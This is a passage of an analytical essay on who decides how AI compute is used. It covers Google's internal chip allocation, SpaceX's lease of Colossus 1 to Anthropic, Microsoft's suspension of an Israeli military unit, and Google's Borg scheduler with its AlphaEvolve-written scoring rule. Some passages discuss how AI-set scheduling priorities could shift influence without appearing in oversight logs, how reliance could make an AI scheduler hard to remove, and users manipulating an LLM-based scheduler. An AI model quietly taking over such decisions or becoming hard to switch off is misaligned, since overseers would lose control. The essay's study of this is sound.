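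Google agreed to provide Anthropic with five gigawatts of TPU capacity over five years, according to The Next Web's *Google has sold so much TPU capacity* (2026). That is more than twice OpenAI's entire capacity at the end of 2025. The value of Google Cloud's signed but unfulfilled contracts nearly doubled in one quarter, to more than $460 billion, and such contracts commit Google to supplying chips it has not yet installed.

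In the summer of 2025, Andrew Dai, then a researcher in Google's AI lab, noticed that Gemini, Google's main AI model, could not tell from photographs who was winning a board game. He wanted to build models that understand images better, but concluded that he could not get enough compute at Google and left to found a company, Elorian. He told Bloomberg that a large training run in 2024 had led Google to pause some research projects for about three months, which caused some people to abandon their work. Google still sets aside a pool of compute for individual researchers, he said, but little is available when it is training a large model. Researchers who want more therefore tend to choose short-term questions whose answers might improve the next version of Gemini.

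Researchers working on Gemini could also run short of compute. Ioannis Antonoglou had plenty when he worked on AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go. But when he later worked on Gemini, he thought Google gave too little compute to post-training, the stage that refines a model after its main training. He left in 2024 and co-founded ReflectionAI.

Another former DeepMind researcher, Anna Goldie, said that at her new company she no longer has to ask "like 10 layers above me for permission". Google had offered her more compute to stay, about as much as her startup later obtained after raising $335 million. Someone at Google evidently had the authority to allocate that much to keep one researcher.

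Google replied that it has a "rigorous, ongoing process" for directing compute to its most important priorities, and that it balances the needs of current customers and users against long-term research. It neither confirmed nor denied the pause in 2024. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, has said that company leaders focus on giving DeepMind the resources to build cutting-edge models, "because it's a foundation for everything we do". This is consistent with most of the researchers' complaints, because a company can put Gemini first and still leave little compute for a DeepMind researcher who wants to study something else.

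SemiAnalysis's *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking* (Kan, Brookhart and colleagues, 2026) argues that DeepMind no longer comes first because Google Cloud has won the internal contest for chips. It estimates that Google will sell more than 20% of all the TPUs shipped between the third quarter of 2026 and the end of 2027 directly to Anthropic, in addition to those it rents out. Meta and SpaceX, in its view, sell spare capacity on terms that let them take it back for research. Google cannot expect to recover chips that it sells or commits for years.

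Kan and colleagues also report that Google replaced DeepMind's leadership on 5 August 2026, and that its co-founder Demis Hassabis no longer runs it day to day. They take this as a sign that Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, had prevailed. That is a guess about internal politics from analysts who sell research to investors. The Straits Times' *Microsoft beats expectations fuelled by Azure cloud business* (2026) reports that Google Cloud's revenue doubled to $30.7 billion in the September quarter. This growth fits Kan and colleagues' argument but doesn't prove it, because Google was also adding chips and, they say, its cloud revenue now includes sales of complete TPU systems. DeepMind could have received more compute than before while the cloud business grew faster.

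### The Google Brain credit market

Until 2023, Google had two AI labs. DeepMind, in London, had a more top-down structure, while researchers at Google Brain pursued their own projects with little supervision. Dai and Goldie told Bloomberg that Brain gave each researcher credits to spend on chips in an internal market, where the price rose and fell with demand.

They did not describe the exact rules, but a simple example shows how such a market can work. Suppose 200 researchers each receive 100 credits a week, and 10,000 hours of chip time are available. If everyone spends all their credits, 20,000 credits buy 10,000 hours, so the price is 2 credits an hour and each researcher gets 50 hours. If half of them are on holiday and spend nothing, the price falls to 1 credit and each of the others gets 100 hours. Ten colleagues who believe in an idea can combine their credits and get ten times as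 much time for it as one person could.

Goldie said researchers pooled their credits and used those of teammates who were asleep or on holiday. A project's size therefore depended partly on how many colleagues would give up their credits for it. Someone more senior presumably decided how many chips the market had and how many credits each person received, but researchers could choose among projects without a manager agreeing that a project was important.

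This system works poorly for large models, which need a great deal of compute in one place. In the simple market above, 100 researchers would have to give up all their credits for three months to supply a training run with half of the chip time. This mattered less when models were small. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, Google began investing heavily in large language models, and in 2023 it merged Brain with DeepMind to catch up.

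Setting priorities centrally lets managers assemble enough chips for a large run and protect it from interruption. It also makes it harder to continue with an idea that senior people do not value. Tom McGrath, who left Google in 2023, told Bloomberg that some researchers at the top labs work on language models because otherwise they "won't have any accelerators", meaning AI chips. Dai and Goldie provide no evidence about which system produced better research, but their account shows that far fewer people could decide how to use a large block of capacity after the merger, even though Google owned the chips throughout.

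### How few people make the choice

The evidence from the two companies has different weaknesses. Microsoft's executives were speaking to investors, whom they cannot freely mislead about revenue, but they could choose which reasons to give for it. They never said how many chips went to each use. Bloomberg's named former employees mostly run or work for startups, and may want to make Google look slow and bureaucratic to potential recruits. Researchers who were happy with their share of compute were also less likely to leave. Both companies nevertheless confirm that they have too few chips and that their leaders decide which uses come first.

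Nobody in these accounts says how many leaders make these decisions. Pichai spoke of "company leaders". Hood described what would have happened "if I had taken the GPUs" and given them all to Azure. Her wording suggests that she has a large part in the decision, but it may just be a manner of speaking. A few senior executives at each company probably make the largest choices, presumably after hearing from the heads of the competing divisions. Many other people prepare the options and divide each division's share.

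A manager at any of Goldie's ten layers, a number she may have exaggerated, may be able to refuse a researcher's request. But only someone with authority over both the cloud business and DeepMind can move chips from one to the other, so far fewer people can redirect chips than can refuse a request.

Shareholders have even less say over how the chips are divided, an example of the separation of ownership from control that Means described. On the January call, Weiss pointed out that Microsoft's shares were falling in after-hours trading despite strong profits. Investors could sell their shares or press for a different policy, but Hood and Nadella defended the division they had already made.

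Contracts limit what the executives can do. Hood said in January that customers had already contracted for many of the GPUs Microsoft was buying, for most of the chips' useful life. The executives' main decision about those chips was whether to sign the contracts. They have far more freedom over uncommitted chips, which they can assign to products, research or new customers, because they hold what Grossman and Hart called the residual right of control. A list of owners is therefore a good guide to which companies' executives decide how uncommitted chips are used. Hood did not say how much of Microsoft's capacity was uncommitted, and Google's reply to Bloomberg gave no figure either.

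## Colossus 1 and the rights of a tenant

xAI built Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, to train its own AI model, Grok. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026, and in May it rented the whole data center to Anthropic, whose Claude models compete with Grok. Epoch AI puts the capacity of Colossus 1 at about 300,000 H100e, more than half of what xAI's two main sites held at the end of 2025. SpaceX still owns the chips, so the deal makes no difference to a count of owners. In a count of users, the same chips move from SpaceXAI to Anthropic.

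### From training Grok to running Claude

Anthropic announced on 6 May that it would use all the capacity at Colossus 1, which it described as more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. Some of these GPUs are faster than the H100, which is why 220,000 can count as 300,000 H100e. The agreements also cover part of Colossus 2, SpaceX's larger site nearby. SpaceX disclosed in its prospectus, quoted by Simon Willison (2026), that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and less in May and June while capacity was still being added. This rate, $15 billion a year, was more than Anthropic had spent on all its compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI, which suspects that Anthropic was paying a large premium.

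SpaceX had several reasons to give up the site. Musk said the company had already moved its training to Colossus 2. In its prospectus, SpaceX called the deal a way to "monetize unused compute capacity", according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites Bloomberg's explanation that SpaceX had trouble with mismatched chips and with delays in the links between Colossus 1 and its other data centers.

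Mixed chips are a bigger problem for training than for inference. In a large training run, thousands of chips each do part of a step and then exchange results before any can begin the next. If half finish in one second and the other half need two, the faster half sits idle half the time. Engineers can give the slower chips less work, but that makes the run harder to manage. Inference avoids most of this because a small group of chips can answer each request without waiting for the rest. Tom's Hardware therefore argues that a cluster poorly suited to training Grok could still serve Anthropic well.

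Anthropic urgently needed chips for inference. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said revenue and usage had grown at an annual rate of 80-fold in the first quarter of 2026, when the company had planned for tenfold growth, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). Customers had been complaining about Claude's usage limits. On the day it announced the deal, Anthropic doubled the five-hour limits for paying users of Claude Code, its programming tool, and raised other limits. Tom Brown, its chief compute officer, said the new capacity would go mainly to inference for Claude subscribers.

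SpaceX's executives decided only to let Anthropic use Colossus 1's chips. Anthropic's executives decided what kind of work the chips would do, and millions of requests from users and their agents now start most of the individual workloads.

### How a cloud contract divides the decisions

The contract is not public. SpaceX disclosed its price, length and notice period, but not which uses it forbids or when SpaceX may suspend service. But cloud contracts usually divide these decisions between provider and customer in similar ways.

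The tenant chooses which workloads to run and when, and divides the capacity among its own teams and products. It doesn't normally have to explain these choices to the provider. Under an ordinary cloud contract, Anthropic could move 50,000 chips from serving Claude's users to research for a week without asking the provider. It could also leave the chips idle, since it pays for them either way.

The provider's engineers supply power and cooling, replace broken parts and may take machines out of service for repairs. This gives them some control over when a chip is available, but not over what it is used for. The provider also writes acceptable-use rules, which typically ban crimes, attacks on other computers and similar abuses, though a large customer may be able to negotiate them. The provider can use these rules to exclude some workloads, but the tenant decides which of the permitted ones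 to run.

Most contracts also let the provider suspend a customer who breaks the rules, doesn't pay or endangers other customers. Suspension is faster than ending the contract, and the customer may get little or no warning. When the contract expires, the provider decides whether to offer a new one and at what price.

A provider can enforce its rules only against uses it can detect. It can measure electricity, network traffic and storage, and it knows which machines have failed. It may be able to guess the kind of work, because a training run keeps thousands of chips working in sync for weeks, while inference rises and falls with user demand over the day. But it usually has no right to read a customer's data, and encryption may make that impossible. SpaceX could probably tell whether Anthropic was using Colossus 1 mostly for inference, but not what Claude was being asked to do.

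Musk claimed in a post on X that SpaceX could take back the capacity at Colossus 1 if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Euronews (2026) and Fortune (2026) noted that the companies' announcement did not include this condition and that nobody had confirmed it was in the contract. Willison assumed that Musk himself would decide what counts as harming humanity, and called the condition a new supply risk for Anthropic.

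If such a clause exists, it may add less to SpaceX's power than it seems to, because SpaceX can end the agreements on 90 days' notice without giving a reason once the initial period is over. The clause would matter mainly if SpaceX wanted the chips back sooner.

### Six months or a chip's whole life

The longer a contract lasts, the less say the owner has over how a chip will be used. Under the GPU contracts that Hood described, which cover a chip's whole life, Microsoft has almost nothing left to allocate after signing, although it remains responsible for the machines and can enforce its rules.

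Most coverage described the Colossus agreements as a three-year deal worth about $45 billion. Musk disputed this on 28 May. He called the deal "a 180 day lease" with 90 days' notice on either side after that, and said that SpaceX had asked for the short term, Gizmodo reports. A few days later SpaceX amended its prospectus to add that neither party could give notice in the first three months. Those three months plus the 90 days' notice come to about 180 days, which roughly matches Musk's description.

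If the chips had four more years of useful life in May 2026, a contract covering all four would have left SpaceX nothing to allocate. Under the terms Musk described, three and a half of those years were still open, although the early months are worth more than the later ones because chips lose value quickly. Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term* quotes Musk as saying that SpaceX wanted this flexibility "because we might need the compute back".

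The short term also helped SpaceX keep the contract private. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter article comparing the two companies' filings, reports that staff at the American financial regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), asked SpaceX whether it should have filed the agreements. Companies going public must generally file any contract on which their business substantially depends. SpaceX replied that it did not depend on Anthropic, because either side could leave on 90 days' notice and the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers". SpaceX had a legal reason to stress how easily it could replace its tenant, which weakens its reply as evidence, but the shortage of chips makes the claim plausible.

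The companies changed the terms several times between May and October, and Anthropic described the result when it filed for its own share sale. Cape Fear Advisors sets the two versions side by side:

| | June 2026, as SpaceX described it | October 2026, as Anthropic described it |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly fee at full capacity | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion |
| Total if the agreements run to term | $43.75–46.25 billion | Up to $120.5 billion |
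| First chance to give notice | About August 2026 | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for the other |
| Earliest possible end | Early November 2026 | Early April and late May 2027 |

The deal is now much larger, but most of it is still optional. Anthropic expects the last of the capacity in December 2026. Even if it paid the full fee under both agreements from then until the end of May 2027, it would pay $18.6 billion in those six months, or about 15% of the maximum. Either company could cancel most of the rest.

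Very few people need to agree before SpaceX cancels the lease. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Musk would hold about 82.4% of the votes after the company's share sale and could elect a majority of its board. He is also chief executive and chairman. He described the original decision in personal terms, saying he had spent a lot of time with senior people at Anthropic, was impressed by their efforts to make Claude good for humanity, and was then "ok leasing Colossus 1". At Microsoft or Google, several executives would probably have to agree on a decision this large.

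### Microsoft's suspension of an Israeli military unit

SpaceX has not publicly suspended Anthropic, so the best evidence on how suspension works comes from a case involving Microsoft. In August 2025 the *Guardian*, with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* and the Hebrew news site *Local Call*, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud, with much of the data in the Netherlands. Microsoft's terms forbid using its services for mass surveillance of civilians, and the company hired outside lawyers to investigate.

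On 25 September, about seven weeks after the newspaper report, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled some services used by a unit of Israel's defense ministry, including cloud storage and AI. The decision applied to particular subscriptions, and Microsoft continued to work with other parts of the Israeli government, including on cybersecurity.

Smith said the investigators had not looked at the customer's data, because Microsoft had promised its customers privacy. They used Microsoft's own records, such as accounts, internal documents and employees' messages. These supported parts of the *Guardian*'s report, showing how much storage the ministry used in the Netherlands and that it used AI services. Smith credited the newspaper with information that Microsoft could not have obtained itself. An earlier review, which Microsoft described in May 2025,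 had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza.

Microsoft could see that the ministry was storing a lot of data, but journalists with sources elsewhere were the ones who found out what the data was. Until then, a rule against mass surveillance had little effect.

Once Microsoft decided to act, it could clearly stop the unit from using those services, but not necessarily stop the surveillance. The *Guardian* reported that the unit had moved its data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article, well before the suspension, and that it planned to use Amazon's cloud. If so, Microsoft's decision mainly changed which company's computers the unit used. A customer who needs hundreds of thousands of AI chips would find it much harder to move, because few providers have that many available.

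The two cases also differ in how precisely the provider can act. Microsoft sold the ministry separate services under separate subscriptions, so it could switch off some and leave the rest. Anthropic rents whole machines from SpaceX. If SpaceX objected to one use of Claude, it might be unable to stop only that use, and cutting off the machines would also cut off ordinary subscribers.

### Influence without choosing a workload

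An owner may be able to influence what a tenant does without suspending its access. A tenant that badly needs the chips and expects to negotiate a new contract soon may avoid annoying the owner, or agree to requests that no contract obliges it to accept. This influence would not appear in a record of workloads, which would show the tenant making every decision.

The strength of this influence depends on what each side would lose if the contract ended. Suppose a tenant pays $1.25 billion a month for chips that are worth $2 billion a month to it, and the owner could rent them to someone else for $1.1 billion. If the contract ends, the tenant loses $750 million a month and the owner loses $150 million. The owner can therefore ask for a higher price, or for a change in how the tenant uses the chips, as long as the cost to the tenant is below $750 million a month. If the tenant can rent equally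 good chips elsewhere for $1.3 billion, it loses only $50 million a month by leaving, and the owner loses most of its bargaining power.

Anthropic looks fairly dependent by this test. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) notes that either side could end the SpaceX agreements before the capacity meant to replace them arrives. At the full rate, SpaceX alone would charge Anthropic $37.2 billion a year, while Anthropic's longer-term commitments to Google, Amazon, Microsoft and others total about $45.8 billion for the year to September 2027. These sums exaggerate SpaceX's share of the chips, since short-term compute costs more, but Anthropic could hardly lose that much capacity without cutting its customers' usage limits or its own research. Another $213.8 billion of commitments can be cancelled or depends on conditions such as other companies' financing, and Anthropic expects only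 $4.3 billion of it to fall due by the end of September 2027.

SpaceX has other customers for its computing capacity. Google, which owns more AI compute than any other company, agreed to rent capacity from SpaceX for $920 million a month starting in October 2026, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up*. Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Warns SpaceX Could Pull Back Anthropic’s $45B AI Compute Deal* reports that Musk said SpaceX was discussing similar deals with other companies, and warned that it could take back Anthropic's capacity if its own supply became "super tight".

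But SpaceX would also lose revenue if it evicted Anthropic. One customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, provided 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, about $5 billion. SpaceX may not need the older site back for Grok, because it is expanding Colossus 2, which Epoch AI expected to reach about 1.4 million H100e. A threat to evict Anthropic is therefore believable only if another tenant is ready to pay nearly as much.

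There is little evidence that SpaceX has used this bargaining power to change what Anthropic does. The most plausible example would be a change in Claude's behavior. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* recounts that in February, three months before the deal, Musk wrote that Claude "hates Whites & Asians, especially Chinese, heterosexuals and men" and told Anthropic to "Fix it". By May he had changed his mind about the company, which he attributed to what he had learned about its existing work. Neither company has said that Anthropic changed Claude to get the chips. Musk was still mocking Anthropic in November, which suggests that the contract had not made the companies allies.

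A private concession might leave no public record. The best-documented effect of Anthropic's need for chips is that it pays more for short-term compute. In its amended filing, Anthropic put its spending on such compute at $5.0 billion for a single quarter. The higher price affects how much compute Anthropic can afford, but it doesn't let SpaceX choose any of the work.

Anthropic's recent contracts are consistent with a tenant trying to protect itself. The October terms delayed by about five months the earliest date on which SpaceX could give notice. This also benefited SpaceX, because Anthropic cannot leave either. Anthropic has also begun leasing chips directly and placing them in data centers that other companies run for it, an approach it calls Anthropic Direct. A company that leases its chips from one firm and its building from another can replace one without losing the other. By 10 November,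 Anthropic had disclosed about $900.9 billion in commitments, almost all for computing and infrastructure.

Musk can next give notice in January 2027. If Anthropic changed its rules for Claude around then in a way that SpaceX had publicly demanded, without another obvious reason, that would be much stronger evidence of an owner's influence than anything so far. A higher price would not be evidence of that influence, only of a shortage of chips.

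## Google's Borg scheduler and the rule that AI wrote for it

After Google's executives have divided its machines among the company's units, a program called Borg picks a machine for each piece of work. *Yet More Google Compute Cluster Trace Data* (Wilkes, 2020) reports that Borg supports the company's whole computing fleet, including the machines behind its cloud products. Since 2024 at the latest, part of Borg's method for choosing a machine has come from an AI system.

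*Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* (Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues, 2015) describes Borg's design after more than a decade of use. *Borg: the Next Generation* (Tirmazi, Barker and colleagues, 2020) analyses records from eight Borg clusters for May 2019. Both papers deal with ordinary processors and memory rather than AI chips, and Google has probably changed many details since.

### How a job gets a machine

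Borg manages machines in groups called cells, with a median size of about 10,000 machines. A Google employee submits a job, which consists of one or more tasks that all run the same program. The employee states the job's priority and how much processor time and memory each task needs. Programs submit jobs too. Google's older large-scale data-processing systems, for example, had a controller that submitted a main job and a set of worker jobs. So software was starting workloads at Google long before AI agents did, though it followed fixed instructions that people had written.

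Borg first checks the job against the user's quota, which limits the resources the user's jobs can request at a given priority, usually for some months. Verma and colleagues give the example of 20 tebibytes of memory at production priority in one cell until the end of July. If a job exceeds the quota, Borg rejects it immediately. Google sets quotas outside Borg, when it plans how many machines it needs, and charges its own teams more for quota at higher priority. Everyone has unlimited quota at the lowest priority, but a job submitted there may wait a long time for a free machine.

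An accepted job joins a queue. Borg works through the queue from highest to lowest priority and alternates among users at the same priority, so that one user's huge job does not hold up everyone else's. For each task, it looks for machines with the right hardware and enough free capacity. Capacity used by lower-priority tasks counts as free, because Borg can evict those tasks.

Borg then scores the machines that fit. A machine scores better if Borg would have to evict few tasks from it, if it already has the necessary software, and if the new task would fill it efficiently. Borg also tries to spread a job over several power supplies so that one failure doesn't stop all of it. If the machine with the best score is too full, Borg evicts lower-priority tasks, beginning with the lowest, until the new task fits, and returns the evicted tasks to the queue. Tasks at production priority, such as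 those that run Gmail, cannot evict one another.

Borg schedules tasks too fast for anyone to check. In 2015, several cells received more than 10,000 tasks a minute, and Borg normally worked through its queue in less than half a second. Between 2011 and 2019, the number of tasks that needed scheduling grew sevenfold in cells of about the same size.

| Step | Where the policy comes from | Does a person review each case? |
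|---|---|---|
| Setting quotas | Google's capacity planning and internal prices | People set each quota, which then covers many jobs |
| Submission | An employee, or a program that an employee set up | Only if a person submits the job |
| Quota check | The quota | No |
| Order in the queue | Google's priority levels and the priority that the user requested | No |
| Search for machines that fit | The job's stated needs | No |
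| Scoring and placement | A formula in Borg's code | No |
| Eviction | Google's priority levels | No |

Borg also makes some decisions that its users never asked for. Most tasks request more than they use, so Borg estimates their real use every few seconds and lets less important work use the difference. Another program, Autopilot, predicts what a job will need and automatically changes the job's limits. In 2019, Borg had allocated more processor time and memory in total to the jobs in these cells than the machines had. If too many tasks need their full share at once, Borg has to stop some of them.

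Borg records every submission, but its records only partly show who started the work. The "user" in the 2019 data may be a developer or a whole group. Google uses the name for accounting and security, and the name doesn't show whether a person or a program submitted a particular job. A person could still review nearly all the computing by looking only at the largest 1% of jobs, which Tirmazi and colleagues found used over 99% of the resources.

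### How AlphaEvolve found a scoring rule

Borg's scoring formula is designed to avoid stranded resources, which are left over when a machine runs out of one resource but still has plenty of another. For example, a machine with 100 gigabytes of free memory but no free processor time cannot take another job. Google's engineers had worked on this problem for years. Their first formula spread work evenly over all machines, which left too little room on any one machine for a large task. The opposite approach, best fit, packs each machine as tightly as possible, but causes trouble when a task needs more than its owner expected. By 2015 they had settled on a compromise that packed machines about 3–5% more efficiently than best fit.

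AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, looks for better programs by repeatedly changing existing ones. The white paper *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes how a person first supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a second program to score new versions. The system then selects an earlier version, shows it to a language model along with other successful ones, and asks for a change. It runs and scores the result, then stores it for later rounds. Bad suggestions do little harm because they score poorly, and the search can continue through thousands of them.

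For Borg, the starting program was the scoring rule Google already used. The researchers tested new versions in a simulator that replayed past workloads from Google's data centers. They then tried the best rule on more recent workloads that had not been used in the search, found that it still beat the existing one, and deployed it across the whole fleet.

The new rule is only a few lines long. Let *c* be the fraction of a machine's free processor time that a job would take, and *m* the fraction of its free memory. The machine's score is

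−(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

and a higher score is better. The last two terms add up to 2 if *c* and *m* are equal, and to more if they are not. If a job would take all of a machine's free processor time and a quarter of its memory, they add up to 4.25. The rule therefore prefers machines on which the job would use up both resources at about the same rate. The first two terms add a milder preference for machines with more free space.

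The rule affects only the ranking of machines that Borg has already found suitable, and Borg weighs it alongside other goals. The rule cannot admit a job that exceeds its quota or put a job on a machine that lacks the necessary hardware.

### Two machines and one more job

Suppose machine A has 8 free processor cores and 16 gigabytes of free memory, while machine B has 4 cores and 32 gigabytes. A job arrives that needs 4 cores and 8 gigabytes. A simple version of best fit adds *c* and *m* and picks the machine with the higher total, because the job would fill more of it.

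| | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Free at the start | 8 cores, 16 GB | 4 cores, 32 GB |
| Share the job would take | *c* = 0.5, *m* = 0.5 | *c* = 1, *m* = 0.25 |
| Best fit (*c* + *m*) | 1 | 1.25, so it picks B |
| AlphaEvolve's rule | −3, so it picks A | −5.5 |

A second job then arrives that needs 4 cores and 24 gigabytes. Under best fit, it has to wait because machine A has too little memory and machine B has 24 gigabytes left but no cores. Under AlphaEvolve's rule, machine B still has room for it, so both jobs run. The two jobs have the same priority and are within their quotas under either rule.

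AlphaEvolve's rule isn't always better than best fit. If the second job had needed 8 cores and 16 gigabytes, it would have fitted on machine A under best fit but had to wait under the new rule. Which rule is better depends on the jobs that tend to arrive, so Google tested its candidates on its own past workloads. The same formula might do worse at another company.

Priority can also override the score. If the second job in the original example had a higher priority than the first, Borg could evict the first job from machine B and restart it on machine A. Both would then run even under best fit, though the first would be interrupted. A bad scoring rule therefore probably harms low-priority work the most.

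### What the 0.7% covers

Novikov and colleagues report that the rule continuously recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources, which would otherwise be stranded, and that measurements across Google's fleet confirmed the simulator's results. Google DeepMind's announcement *AlphaEvolve* (2025) gives the same figure and adds that the rule had been in production for over a year. If Google had a million machines, recovering 0.7% of its resources would be like adding another 7,000.

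The number comes from Google alone, and outsiders could not easily check it. Google had an interest in publicising AlphaEvolve, which it now sells. The number is still plausible because it is small. The engineers' compromise had gained 3–5% over best fit on a somewhat different measure, and a later search could reasonably find a little more.

Google does not seem to have updated the figure. Google Cloud repeats it in a post offering AlphaEvolve to businesses. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), published in May, calls the system a core part of Google's infrastructure and lists newer uses, such as designing TPUs and finding rules for what to keep in a computer's fast memory. It reports no new result for Borg.

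The 0.7% figure is also weak evidence about AI chips, because the published rule is based only on processor time and memory. It doesn't show that AlphaEvolve freed 0.7%, or 35,000, of the roughly 5 million H100e that Google owned. AlphaEvolve saved time on AI chips directly by finding a faster way to split up a calculation used in training Gemini, which reduced the total training time by 1%.

Google could instead have trained a neural network to place jobs through deep reinforcement learning, in which the network learns by trial and error. Novikov and colleagues write that they chose AlphaEvolve partly because engineers can read the code it produces, so they can work out why a job went to a particular machine, fix mistakes, predict what the code will do and deploy it easily. They also say that the code performed better, so Google did not have to trade performance for readability. Its decision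 therefore does not show whether it would still choose readable code if an unreadable network packed machines 5% more tightly.

### Other schedulers designed by AI

Researchers outside Google have since tried the same method on many scheduling problems. *Barbarians at the Gate* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used OpenEvolve, a free program based on AlphaEvolve, for 11 problems in computer systems. One was how to finish a job by its deadline as cheaply as possible using spot instances. These are rented machines that cost 60–90% less than usual, but the cloud company can take them back at any time.

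The best published rule for this problem compares a job's progress with a steady pace. If the job is behind, it takes any available spot instance, even one that will disappear before the job has properly started. The rule that OpenEvolve found also tracks how reliable spot instances have been recently. If they have been coming and going and there is still time, the job waits. In simulations, this rule saved an average of 7% more than the published one, and up to 16.7% more on some workloads, while meeting every deadline. The search took five hours and cost less than $20. The final test apparently included the 30% of workloads that had guided the search, so the average may be slightly too high.

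*Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same group, shows how much a single search can depend on luck. It repeated each search three times with newer language models and compared OpenEvolve with two similar tools. On the spot-instance problem, OpenEvolve's rules this time cost more on average than the published human rule, by 6% with one model and 11% with the other. Rules from another tool, GEPA, cost 2.5% and 6% less than the human rule. Results were steadier when jobs could move between regions, with rules from both tools costing 12–14% less than a human-written one. On a problem about copying data between clouds, none of the reported averages beat the human design. The searches were shorter than in the earlier study, which may explain some of the difference.

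These tests show that AI can often improve a scheduling rule cheaply when a program can measure the result. They are weaker evidence about real clusters because most used simulators. Cheng and colleagues write that the solutions are "only as strong as their evaluators". For example, if a simulator ignores the time needed to restart an evicted job, the search may find a rule that evicts jobs constantly.

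AI can also write the scheduler inside a single computer, which decides which program gets the processor next. *MorphSched* (2026) uses AI to write Linux schedulers for particular workloads. These schedulers improved the main measure of performance by an average of 26.5% over Linux's standard scheduler, and by up to 87.3%. The gains are much larger than Google's 0.7%, but they are measured against a scheduler that has to work tolerably well for everyone, while Google had spent years adapting its own to its workloads.

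Few such rules appear to be running in large clusters. The 2026 survey *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* compares studies that used language models to improve the software that manages AI systems. Among those it compares on scheduling and similar work, only the AlphaEvolve study reports deployment in production.

### Three degrees of delegation

It matters a lot whether AI writes a rule that people can inspect, applies a learned policy while the system runs, or sets the priorities. The evidence is strong only for AI-written rules. With AlphaEvolve, people chose the goal, tested the result and could read the whole formula before deploying it. Readable code gives less protection if nobody reads it, and people are less likely to read it when an AI system writes a new scheduler for every workload.

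There is also some evidence of learned policies running live. *LAVA* (2024) describes a model that predicts how long each virtual machine, the part of a computer that a cloud customer rents, will keep running. This helps Borg because when all the virtual machines on a computer end at about the same time, the whole computer becomes free for something large. Google's engineers built the model into Borg and found that each prediction took about 9 millionths of a second in production. They test a new version on a small part of the fleet before releasing it widely, but nobody reviews its individual predictions. So Google uses learned models in Borg, despite its reasons for preferring readable code in AlphaEvolve's case. However, the model's prediction is only one input to the score that Borg uses to choose a computer.

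A language model could play a larger part in scheduling by interpreting users' requests. *Cluster Workload Allocation* (2026) describes a prototype in which users say in ordinary language how they want their jobs placed, and a language model turns this into instructions for the scheduler. The prototype sometimes missed a request completely. The paper warns that a biased model could treat some users unfairly, and that users could write requests designed to manipulate it. In either case, a user's share of computing power would depend partly on how the model interpreted a request.

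None of these studies describes a working cluster in which AI sets quotas or decides whose work comes first. *Towards Agentic OS* (2025) comes closest. It describes a research prototype for Linux in which AI agents study a workload, infer what it needs and write a scheduler to match. The agents choose a goal that a person would otherwise specify, such as a quick response or a high total output. But they do this for a workload on one computer, and don't rank one team's research above another's. A company could let AI set its internal priorities without publishing the fact, so the lack of examples is only weak evidence that nobody does.

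### Does better placement transfer influence?

One objection to including Borg in a study of influence is that packing machines well takes nothing away from anyone. People still decide how much computing power each team can use and which work is most important. AlphaEvolve's rule makes room for more jobs under the same policy. Google's engineers also chose the goal, and almost everyone at Google would presumably agree that stranded memory is a waste.

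The objection is largely right about the rule that Google deployed, which has no information about who submitted a job or what it is for. The rule isn't perfectly neutral, because some mixtures of jobs fit better than others. In the example above, a team with memory-heavy jobs gained, while a team with larger, balanced jobs would have lost. But any scoring rule has such effects, including those engineers wrote by hand, and a team that loses out can buy quota at a higher priority.

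This would change if the score began to reflect whose work is more valuable. Suppose Google asked an AI system to maximise the value of finished work instead of minimising stranded resources, and let it estimate the value of each job. At the lowest priority, where everyone has unlimited quota and there is rarely enough room, those estimates would largely decide which projects ran, even though the quotas and priority levels would look the same as before. Something similar could happen without anyone deciding that one team's work was less important, because a learned model might keep putting that team's jobs last if they often ran longer than expected.

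A log of who starts and approves workloads would show neither change, because the same people and programs would submit the same jobs under the same quotas. Only the waiting times would differ. A cell that receives 10,000 tasks a minute places 14.4 million a day, and a single decision to deploy a scoring rule governs them all. To notice a shift in influence, someone would have to record who approved the rule and what it was meant to achieve, and compare how long different teams waited before and after it was deployed.

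Influence could also shift if a company became unable to go back to its old rule. Google can still go back easily. Work that fits on 1,000 machines under AlphaEvolve's rule would need about 1,007 under the previous one, and spare capacity could probably absorb the difference. But if an AI scheduler let a company do the same work with 1,000 machines that had once required 1,300, the company would probably buy fewer machines. Turning the scheduler off would then leave almost a quarter of the work without a machine until the company could buy more. Its executives would keep the right to replace the scheduler, but they would find that right hard to use, like the owner of Hart's coal mine, who cannot do without the manager.

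## OpenAI in 2026, where agents start work and people set limits

Google's Borg assigns a job to machines after a person or a fixed program submits it. At OpenAI, AI agents now start some of the work themselves. Researchers ask coding agents, mainly the company's own Codex, to write code, launch experiments, watch training runs and find out why something failed. Compute goes to both the agents' own inference and the experiments they start.

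Nearly everything outsiders know about this comes from OpenAI, which chose what to measure and publish and calls its methods preliminary. It published *Research acceleration* (2026) on 6 September and updated the figures on 18 November in a second post with the same title.

### Agent hours and human hours

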